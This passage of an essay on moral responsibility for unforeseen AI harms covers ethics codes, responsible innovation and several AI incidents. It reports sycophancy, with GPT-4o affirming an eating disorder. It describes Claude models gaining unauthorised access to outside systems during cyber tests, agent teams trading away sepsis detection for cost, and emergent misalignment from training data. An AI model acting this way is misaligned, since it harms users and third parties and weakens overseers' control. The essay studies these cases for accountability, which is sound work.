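Since the discovery, researchers have begun to test foresight directly. This is easier for the side effects of training than for effects on society, because a team can train the model and see whose prediction was right. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built an automated search for data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). The search produced 6,575 data sets covering eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown.

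They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict what training on 64 data sets would do. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who knew the answer 26% of the time and guessed otherwise would get the same score (26% + half of the remaining 74% = 63%). A leading AI model was right in 86% of trials, equivalent to knowing the answer 72% of the time.

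The 64 data sets ranged from predictable to surprising, but Ye and colleagues had looked for surprising ones, so researchers would probably do better on ordinary training data. In a real project, however, developers aren't given a test with even odds and have to think of the side effect themselves. Ye and colleagues also mention a real case in which a data set about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

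Researchers cannot always foresee how a model will behave by reading its training data carefully. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and then generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, although a human reader would have seen nothing wrong with the numbers.

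Other methods look inside the model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested a way to predict unintended behaviour before training. The method took between a tenth and just over a quarter of the computing time needed for the training itself. It detected risks that were all missed by searching the data for suspicious keywords or meanings, but its estimates of their size could be far off. In one case it predicted a behaviour in 23% of answers, and after training the figure was 63%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Some of the information needed to foresee the effects of training is therefore available beforehand to researchers who can interpret it.

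### Nobody could have known, or nobody looked?

People often describe both kinds of harm as "unintended consequences". Do and colleagues quote Parvin and Pollock's complaint that such loose language lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what it would have taken to foresee the harm. Nobody had looked for it in the case of the drug research or the online demo. The drug researchers needed someone to ask them about misuse, and the researcher with the demo needed to remember that strangers on the internet like to break things.

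Emergent misalignment is a harder case. Before 2025, even a careful developer had little reason to suspect that training a model on flawed code would lead it to praise Nazis, and the experts' surprise suggests that the effect was unforeseeable at the time. But a few harmless questions were enough to reveal it in a finished model. A company could therefore have caught the fault by testing the model before release, even though it could not have predicted it. Its testers would have had to try more than dangerous requests, because the model looked safe when asked for a napalm recipe, which is the sort of test most people would think of first.

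What counts as unforeseeable also changes over time. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on careless data today can know that it may become broadly misaligned, even if they can't say how. If AI models can also predict the side effects of ordinary training data as well as they did in the test by Ye and colleagues, having a model read the data before training would be an easy precaution, and a team that skipped it could hardly claim that the effects were unforeseeable.

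## What do codes ask of researchers when a harm was not foreseen?

A team that learns after release that its model does something nobody expected may have four kinds of duty: to *look* into the problem, *warn* people at risk, *repair* the harm already done, and *refrain* from offering the system any longer. Looking, warning and refraining can also be duties before release. Few codes contain all four, and their wording ranges from "must" to "strive to". The Japanese AI society JSAI is a useful example of how a learned society chooses among these duties, because it published a draft in June 2016 and a very different final text in February 2017.

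### How a magazine cover led to a code

In 2014 JSAI gave its journal the shorter title *Artificial Intelligence* and a new cover, a cartoon-style picture of a girl cleaning a room. According to Ema (2018), in *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, the society explained that she was a vacuum cleaner in human form. Feminists criticised the picture, the argument spread on social networks, and the BBC reported it. The criticism prompted the society to think about its social responsibility, and it set up an ethics committee that year.

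JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (2016), a set of slides introducing the committee, lists nine members, including a science fiction novelist and a science writer. The chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, told JSAI's 2017 meeting that the members had struggled to agree on what AI ethics was, or even on what AI was. AI was booming, and the committee feared that people outside the field would rush out something like "three laws of AI", or use AI ethics as a political or marketing tool. It drafted a code for researchers to give people something concrete to argue about.

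### Tutiya: researchers must first decide what they answer for

The committee presented the draft on 6 June 2016, at an open discussion during JSAI's annual conference. One panellist, Shun Tutiya, argued in *「人工知能の倫理」?* (土屋, 2016) that AI researchers were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for the results of their research, and because they were only one part of a society that contains AI. For the same reasons, he thought a code was indispensable. He compared it to the Hippocratic oath and said that by adopting one, researchers would declare that they were not a cult.

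Tutiya then sorted the draft's articles into duties that researchers have as citizens and duties that they have as experts. The first are to obey the law, respect privacy, be fair and not harm others. The second are to be honest about a system's limits, verify its results and warn of its dangers. The distinction is useful for unforeseen harm because everyone should pay for damage they cause, but only someone who understands a model can test it properly.

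His last piece of advice was not to promise what you cannot do, which fits Boddington's point that codes presume researchers have control. A researcher can promise to run tests and publish the results, but not to prevent every danger.

### What JSAI kept and what it dropped

The preamble of JSAI's draft ethics code, *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), acknowledged that because AI is general-purpose and potentially autonomous, it may affect people in areas that researchers cannot anticipate, and that their work may harm the public whether or not they intend it. The draft applied to all AI researchers, who would vow to comply.

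JSAI put the draft online the next day and published replies to comments from the meeting on 30 June. After further comments, the committee finished a new version in December, and in February 2017 JSAI announced that its board had approved the guidelines. The table compares the draft with the Japanese text of the final version, *人工知能学会 倫理指針*.

| Draft code, June 2016 | Final guidelines, February 2017 |
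|---|---|
| 1. Must remove threats to human safety | 1. Strive to remove them |
| 2. Be honest; a duty to explain a system's limits | 6. Be honest and explain the limits, without the word "duty" |
| 3. Do not discriminate, with a list of grounds such as race and sex | 4. Take care not to discriminate in development; no list |
| 4. Keep improving one's skills | 8. The same, and support others who want to |
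| 5. Must verify the results of one's AI and warn society of potential dangers | 7. The same, still with "must" |
| 6. Educate the public and correct its misconceptions | 8. Strive to deepen public understanding, and learn from the public |
| 7. Obey the law; take responsibility for one's conduct where one judges that the law does not fit the technology | 2. Obey the law |
| 8. Do not harm others; minimise the chance of harm; should repair unintended harm or, failing that, reduce it | 2. Do not harm others, for example through their data or property; do not use AI with intent to harm |
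| 9. Respect privacy; no new uses of personal data without consent | 3. Respect privacy and follow the relevant laws |
| 10. On discovering misuse, must demand an explanation and act to prevent it if there is no good one; whistleblowers must not suffer | 7. Strive to prevent misuse and to protect whistleblowers |
| No equivalent | 5. Pay attention to safety and control; strive to inform and alert users |
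| No equivalent | 9. AI must be able to follow the guidelines to become a member of society |

The duties to verify results and to warn remained at full strength. They also best suit unforeseen harm, because members must verify all of their AI's results, including those that no article mentions. Article 5 added a weaker duty to alert users.

The draft required researchers to act once they discovered misuse. Under the final text, members only have to try to act, but they should do so even before any misuse occurs.

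The final version omits the duty to repair unintended harm and the statement that researchers cannot anticipate everything AI may affect. Its preamble mentions only misuse and abuse as sources of harm. This changes the emphasis, because when harm comes from misuse, someone other than the researcher is at least partly at fault.

Matsuo (2017) credits the changes to comments from the public, ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee, but does not explain them one by one. Tutiya's argument suggests two possible reasons for dropping the duty to repair harm. The one that fits better is his warning against promising the impossible, since researchers can often test a system and publish a warning when they have neither the money nor the access to repair the harm. This would also explain why "must remove" threats became "strive to remove" them. The other is that repairing harm is a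 citizen's duty and so doesn't need to be in a professional code, but this is unconvincing because JSAI kept other citizens' duties, such as obeying the law.

The guidelines also bind fewer people than the draft would have, and less firmly. They apply only to JSAI's members, who in the Japanese text "try" to act in line with them. In the stricter official English version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, members "shall undertake and comply with" the guidelines and "need to eliminate" threats to safety. Someone who reads only the English could easily miss how much the committee softened its draft.

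### No plan to check, and an article for machines

When JSAI released the guidelines, Matsuo wrote that they were "not intended to come into practice immediately". The committee had "no pressing plan" for a system to check whether manuscripts or research projects followed them, though it would consider one if most of the public and the members wanted it. For the time being, the aim was to start a conversation with the public by "expressing what is obvious", that the society does research for everyone's benefit. Matsuo quoted Tutiya, who had praised JSAI for letting people know that researchers "are not mad scientists".

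This modest aim helps explain the loss of the repair clause. A text meant to introduce researchers to the public does not need to settle who compensates whom. But the same aim also meant that even the duties to look and to warn, which were still worded with "must", had no procedure to support them.

Under Article 9, the most unusual of the nine, an AI must be able to follow the guidelines as JSAI's members do in order to become a member of society, or something close to one. Matsuo compared this to the Three Laws of Robotics, which robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction must obey. He thought the idea would appeal to a public that had grown up with the friendly cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. The committee wanted the article to provoke questions, such as what it means to be a member of society and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical guidelines. People in the European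 Union were already discussing whether robots should have legal personhood. Matsuo told the 2017 meeting that the technology did not yet exist.

Ema, who sat on the committee, was more cautious a year later, attributing the article to researchers' desire to create human-like AI. Given how many people still lack adequate rights, Ema called for closer thought about what it would mean to accept an AI as a quasi-member of society.

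Article 9 sets a condition that an AI must meet, but it doesn't specify who must test for it, or who is responsible if an AI passes the test and later misbehaves and causes unforeseen harm.

JSAI does not seem to have revised the guidelines since then. The committee's list of JSAI news from August 2021 to June 2026 includes a 2023 message about large generative models and a 2026 recommendation for the society's 40th anniversary, but no revision.

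### ACM: reassess the system or do not deploy it

ACM's 2018 code includes a duty to repair harm, which JSAI dropped from its draft. The ACM clause, section 1.2 ("Avoid harm"), is also firmer, using "are obliged" where JSAI's draft used "should".

Under the same section of the ACM code, professionals should also carefully analyse the "emergent properties of systems", meaning behaviour that arises from a system as a whole and nobody built into any one part. They must report signs of risk, and if their leaders do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle. But they should assess the situation carefully first, because a misguided report can also do harm.

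Section 2.5 asks for "extraordinary care" in identifying the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently "as the system evolves in use, or it should not be deployed".

How much this clause covers depends on what "evolves" means. In *ACM Code of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, the task force that wrote the code said the guidance in section 2.5 was about releasing self-modifying systems. On that reading, the clause would not apply to a model that stays the same after release. But the clause's criterion is whether anyone can predict the risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that tests before release do not reliably predict them. An unchanged model can also gain new users and new uses. A broader reading seems more sensible, and under it section 2.5 applies to nearly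 every advanced AI model.

ACM says professionals should understand "the improbability of anticipating every possible operating condition" and still take responsibility for their work. Section 3.7 adds that when a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no appropriate standard of care exists for it, professionals have to make sure that somebody develops one.

Most of the code's demands use the word "should". The task force counted 76 uses of "should" and three of "must" in its third draft, and defended the choice by arguing that principles can conflict. Someone who "must" follow two incompatible principles will violate the code whatever they do, whereas "should" lets them explain why they put one principle first. This is a good argument, but "should" also helps a researcher who did nothing and afterwards claims to have been weighing the principles.

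The society's ethics committee can recommend updates to the code, but ACM's description of the committee mentions none in progress.

### Norway: precaution needs some evidence

Norway's national committee for research ethics in science and technology (NENT) published its *Statement on research ethics in artificial intelligence* in 2019. The committee advises researchers and authorities and does not punish anyone, but Norwegian law makes researchers and their institutions responsible for ensuring that their research is ethically sound.

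JSAI removed its admission that researchers can't anticipate everything, whereas NENT made uncertainty one of its nine main points. Under NENT's guidelines, researchers must state how certain their results are and assess the risks that follow from them. The uncertainty may be about how a system develops, how people use it, or which values its designers built into it. NENT also includes the consequences of *not* developing a technology, which the Japanese and American texts largely omit. For example, a team that withholds a medical model can also cause unforeseen harm.

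NENT wants researchers and policymakers to recognise "unknown unknowns", future consequences that nobody has yet thought of. To address these, it recommends systematic research into the risks of AI, and it asks funders and authorities to make that research interdisciplinary. This is reasonable, but it gives individual researchers little to do about unknown unknowns in their own projects.

The more specific *precautionary principle* requires people to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain", without waiting for proof. NENT limits the principle to cases where there is some plausible knowledge, and excludes "full uncertainty". Some such limit is necessary, because any project might have effects that nobody has imagined, and so might cancelling it. But the limit means that the principle gives no protection against a harm until somebody has at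 least thought of it. NENT still considers the principle relevant to much existing AI, whose risks are well enough established. It asks fairly little of AI researchers, only that they describe and communicate the risks in their field.

### Applying the duties to a released model

Suppose a university team releases an open-weight model that helps tenants write letters to their landlords. The team tests it on 2,000 complaints and finds nothing wrong. Four months later, a housing charity in another city that runs the model as a chatbot notices that the model often advises tenants to stop paying rent when they mention a child. Nobody trained it to do this. Forty tenants have followed the advice, and three have lost their homes.

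No clause in any of the texts mentions such a case, so the team has to rely on the general duties.

| Duty | JSAI draft (2016) | JSAI guidelines (2017) | ACM (2018) | NENT (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Must verify results | Must verify results | Analyse emergent properties; reassess often | Assess risk and uncertainty |
| Warn | Must warn society | Must warn society | Report signs of risk; if necessary, blow the whistle | Communicate risk and uncertainty |
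| Repair | Should repair or reduce unintended harm | None | Obliged to undo or mitigate it | None for people already harmed |
| Refrain | Must remove threats to safety and act on misuse | Strive to do both | Do not deploy what you cannot keep reassessing | Take precautions if harm is plausible |

All of these texts required the team to test the model before release, but none specifies how much testing is enough. Testing on the 2,000 complaints may have satisfied JSAI's duty to verify. Section 2.5 of ACM's code requires more. The team can retest its own copy every month, but it can't see what strangers do with the copies they download. Unless it arranges for users like the charity to report problems, it can't properly reassess the risk in use, and on the broader reading of section 2.5 it should not have released the model. A team that offered the model only through its own website could comply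 much more easily. Section 2.5 is therefore a demanding rule for open-weight research, perhaps more demanding than ACM intended.

How NENT's principle applies depends on how specifically one describes the harm, as foreseeability did in Quinn's case. Bad legal advice in general was plausible, so the team should have warned users about it and told them what the team had not tested, but nobody had reason to suspect the word "child".

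When the charity reports the fault, the team must find out whether it is real. Suppose this takes three weeks, during which more tenants stop paying. JSAI's members must warn society of *potential* dangers, which suggests announcing the problem before the tests are finished. ACM's advice to assess the situation first favours waiting. The task force had this sort of conflict in mind when it chose "should". None of the texts sets a deadline, though IEEE's code uses the word "promptly".

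The codes also differ on whom to tell. Under JSAI's code, the warning goes to society as a whole. Section 2.5 of ACM's code requires professionals to report major risks to "appropriate parties", which the team might take to mean only the charity. Other organisations that had downloaded the model would then keep using it.

The choice of code matters most for **the three evicted families**. A JSAI member who tests the model, publishes a warning and moves on has done everything the final guidelines clearly require. Under NENT, researchers share responsibility for how others use their work, but NENT does not turn this into a duty to people already harmed. ACM's code requires the team to do "as much as possible", which could include publishing a corrected model, asking everyone it can reach to replace the old one, and giving the families evidence that the advice came from a chatbot. It is unclear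 whether the requirement also covers paying the families' rent arrears. The team might reply that the charity is responsible too, because it turned a letter-writing tool into a legal adviser, and ACM's code has no rule for dividing the duty between them.

**Withdrawing the model** is the obvious next step, yet JSAI's guidelines barely address it. The charity used the model in good faith, so the article on misuse doesn't apply, and it would be a stretch to call an eviction a threat to human safety. The closest fit is the general duty in Article 5 to pay attention to safety and control. ACM's section 2.5 supports withdrawal much more clearly, but under section 3.6 developers should warn users long before they end support for a system. Giving that notice here would leave a dangerous model running, so the team would have to depart from section 3.6 and explain why.

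None of the texts sets a general limit on how long these duties last. ACM asks for "continual monitoring" of systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, but a small university model probably doesn't fit that description. If the charity had noticed the fault four years after release, the student who trained the model might have left and the grant might have run out, and it would be unclear who still had to look for the cause.

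## How can researchers plan for behaviour they do not expect, and what part should the public have?

Researchers can take some precautions without knowing what will go wrong. The team behind the tenants' letter-writing model could not have listed the word "child" as a risk, but it could have released the model to a single charity first, given users an address for complaints, and decided in advance what would make it withdraw the model.

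*Responsible innovation* is a general version of this idea, in which researchers keep examining their work while it is under way and change it if necessary. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out the approach in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They thought liability, which is assigned after harm is done, works poorly for technologies whose effects are uncertain, so they emphasised forward-looking responsibility. Their framework has four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

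### What the four parts ask of a research group

*Anticipation* means asking "what if?" about several plausible futures without claiming to know which will happen. The tenants' team might spend an afternoon discussing who else could use its model. Someone would probably think of advice charities, and the team could then test the model as a chatbot as well as a letter-writer.

Researchers also need *reflexivity*, the habit of examining their own assumptions and the limits of what they know. The team may have assumed that tenants would show a letter to somebody before acting on it. People rarely notice such assumptions on their own, so Stilgoe and colleagues suggest placing social scientists or ethicists in the laboratory. They also consider codes of conduct an aid to reflexivity, which is a more modest role for a code than listing every harm.

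*Inclusion* means bringing in people from outside the field while they can still affect the work. Here, they would be tenants, housing lawyers and perhaps landlords. A housing lawyer would know how dangerous withholding rent can be, and might ask to see every answer that recommends it.

The last part, *responsiveness*, is the ability to change course. A team can do the other parts conscientiously and still release the same model because it has promised its funder a public release in March and has no money for more training.

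### SPICE: a balloon test that had to pass a review

Stilgoe and colleagues tried out their ideas on a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its researchers were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as those from large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned an engineering test in which it would pump water through a hose to a balloon tethered one kilometre up.

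The water was harmless, but the test was a small step towards changing the climate on purpose. The research councils that funded SPICE therefore made it pass a "decision gate". According to a summary by Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation, an independent panel judged the team's response to set criteria and advised the councils whether the test should go ahead, and on what conditions. There were five criteria:

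1. The team has identified the risks, is managing them, and they are acceptable.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team has described possible applications and impacts, and has a way to keep reviewing them.
5. The team has a way to find out what the public and other interested groups think.

When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on the first two criteria and wanted more work on the other three. In September the councils postponed the test, while campaign groups called for its cancellation. The SPICE team cancelled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of agreed rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project. The rest of the research continued.

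An ordinary safety review would probably have approved the balloon test because it was safe and legal. The three criteria that delayed it concerned the technology's purpose and who had a say in it. The review could also influence the decision because the panel advised the people who controlled the funding. Stanford University has since similarly made some AI research grants conditional on an ethics review.

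Still, SPICE is a single case, and the people who reported it had worked alongside the project. None of the five criteria covered patents, so the gate was incomplete. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm, but the engineers lost their data because of it.

### Six precautions that need no list of harms

An AI team can apply the same approach in six steps:

1. Test the system before release, on ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones, and with testers who are free to try uses the team never intended.
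2. Release it in stages, to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong.
3. Monitor what it does in use, and give users an easy way to report problems.
4. Write down in advance what result would stop the release, and who decides.
5. Keep the ability to withdraw the system, including a working earlier version that can replace it.
6. Report incidents to the people affected and to others who run similar systems.

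Testing alone is not enough, because tests can miss rare faults that still affect many people. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The tenants' team ran 2,000 tests without finding a fault, so it could be 95% confident that any particular fault affected fewer than about 3/2,000 of uses, or 0.15%. That limit is more reassuring for a small model than for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.15% of those users is 750,000 people.

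The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. The tenants' team evidently had no such sample, since a fault that was common among the charity's users never appeared in 2,000 complaints. Releasing in stages helps because the first users provide a sample of real use, although they may differ from later users.

### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI took most of these precautions before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and still released a version that flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened. *Sycophancy* here means trying to please the user, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. In one case that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats, a user pretended to have an eating disorder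 and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is a real example of how developers can test every part and still learn little about the whole.

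Before release, OpenAI made four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good results, but no specific test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt it was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No test that could block a release over sycophancy |
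| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed good quantitative results. It released the model, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a staged release, and it failed because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to make the model more flattering. A model that has learned to please people will get good ratings from them. Developers who monitor a system therefore need at least one measure that was not used to train it.

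The later steps worked much better. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the weekend it watched early use and read users' feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was in general use for only a few days. OpenAI could withdraw it because it ran on OpenAI's computers and the earlier version was still available.

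The harm was foreseeable. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy. It also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made any of that research part of its checks before release. OpenAI was more surprised by how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

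OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the metrics are good. It also planned to offer volunteers an optional early trial in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Letting testers' concerns block a release is the most useful of these promises against unexpected behaviour, because a tester can notice that something is wrong before anyone can say what it is. But OpenAI still decides, under the same commercial pressure, how much concern is enough to block a release. A rule fixed in advance, such as delaying a release by a week if three of ten testers object, would be harder to set aside.

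A good report also helps others avoid the same mistake. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good analysis of a computer outage. Other developers could learn which checks had failed only from the second account.

### A search for incidents can miss some

OpenAI learned of its problem quickly because millions of people could see it. Unexpected behaviour inside a test is easier to overlook. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

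Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. Staff discovered the gap in August, while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran a first scan over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected, but notice of the fourth incident came at least six months late, and might have come even later if no outsider had needed the files.

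The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in nine of its 43 test runs, when the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. Testing is itself a use of the system, so it needs its own limits and a way to stop it.

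Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. Each factor was known, but their combined effect on a live network was unexpected. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, a response that required some sacrifice from them.

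### Someone has to be responsible for the whole system

Any of the six precautions can fail because everyone leaves it to someone else. Many of the computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed did this. AI agents behave similarly, and researchers can repeat experiments on them dozens of times.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each part to a different coding agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

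One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had two incompatible goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget allowed treatment for only 14. The share of sepsis cases that the program caught therefore showed how far the agents had put safety ahead of cost.

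With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, so it missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't estimate how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

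To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the gap in the news task less well.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably:

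- a group chat, which helped only some models
- having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole
- requiring agents to refer safety concerns to the project manager

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document on the safety requirements of the whole system, and one coding agent became safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It also worked best for writing consulting proposals, which Srinivasan and colleagues tested with Opus 4.1. On the news task, it closed most of the gap, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

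The agents knew from the start which harm to avoid, so the experiment can't show that a safety lead would find a harm nobody had mentioned. But many unexpected faults appear only when someone runs the whole system, and teams with a safety lead were more likely to run it. The experiment involved only Claude models, and human teams may differ. Still, a research group could easily name one person who must test the finished system and may delay its release.

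### How much can an outside reviewer confirm?

A developer that sets its own limits and judges its own tests has a conflict of interest. Outside review is the usual remedy, and METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of how much such review can achieve.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will stop applying as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods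 would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples the public could not see, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

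Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report. A stopping rule restrains a developer very little if the developer can rewrite it and also decides whether a model has reached it, even though there can be good reasons to revise a limit as measurement improves.

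Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works alongside some of those employees in a research centre. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it does not simply approve whatever the company does. But Gyges has a point about authority. METR has no power to hold back a release, whereas the SPICE panel advised funders who could hold back a test.

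A more basic difficulty, in Cotra's view, is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Unlike financial auditors, reviewers of AI risk have few agreed standards to apply, so Cotra wants developers to publish their evidence for more people to examine.

### What the public can add, and what it can't

People who are not experts might also examine a system. JSAI wanted its guidelines to start a conversation with the public, and responsible innovation makes such conversations part of the research.

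One argument for involving the public is that outsiders notice different harms. A housing adviser knows what happens to tenants who stop paying rent, which an engineer may not. In April 2025 it took ordinary users only days to recognise a fault that OpenAI's numerical tests had missed. The other argument is fairness. Medical researchers must ask people before exposing them to a risk, yet nobody asked the tenants, or the job applicant whose diagnosis a chatbot revealed. They would have a claim to be heard even if their views improved nothing, because they bear the loss when something goes wrong.

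SPICE offers some evidence that members of the public can make useful distinctions about unfamiliar technology. In *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* (2013), Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues report on public workshops about the balloon test. The workshops revealed a distinction that a vote for or against the test would not have shown. Almost all participants were willing to consider letting the test go ahead as research, but very few were fully comfortable with using the technology on the climate.

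The GPT-4o update shows that asking people what they like is a poor substitute for discussion. OpenAI had collected thumbs-up ratings from a large number of users, and those ratings helped make the model too agreeable. Each user rated a single reply and had no reason to consider how constant agreement might affect someone in distress.

Sceptics object first that public participation is expensive. Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI laboratories for *Going public* (2023). The interviewees thought it was worthwhile but expensive, and companies had little incentive to be open about it. The laboratories' efforts were piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power, and had little lasting effect. Such consultation may be worse than none, because a company can cite it as evidence of public support.

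Panels may also be unrepresentative. People who volunteer for an early chatbot trial are probably keener on chatbots than most, and the trial may not include anyone in a crisis. Unforeseen harms make it even harder to choose a panel, because organisers don't know who will be harmed. The tenants' team might have consulted fifty tenants without meeting one who had both a child and a rent dispute. Public discussion can help researchers find more possible harms, but it can't replace monitoring after release.

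There is a little evidence that public engagement has changed an AI system. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. They trained one model on the results and another on principles that Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and the difference might have come from how the principles were worded rather than who wrote them. Anthropic also used the research in a product, crediting it in the Claude 3 model card (2024) for a new principle on respect for disability rights.

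One principle is a small result for 1,000 people's effort, and Anthropic was free to ignore the rest. The tenants' team could do better on a small budget by agreeing to answer every objection in writing before release, then showing a draft of the model to ten tenants and two housing advisers.

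## Who is morally responsible when nobody foresaw what an AI would do?

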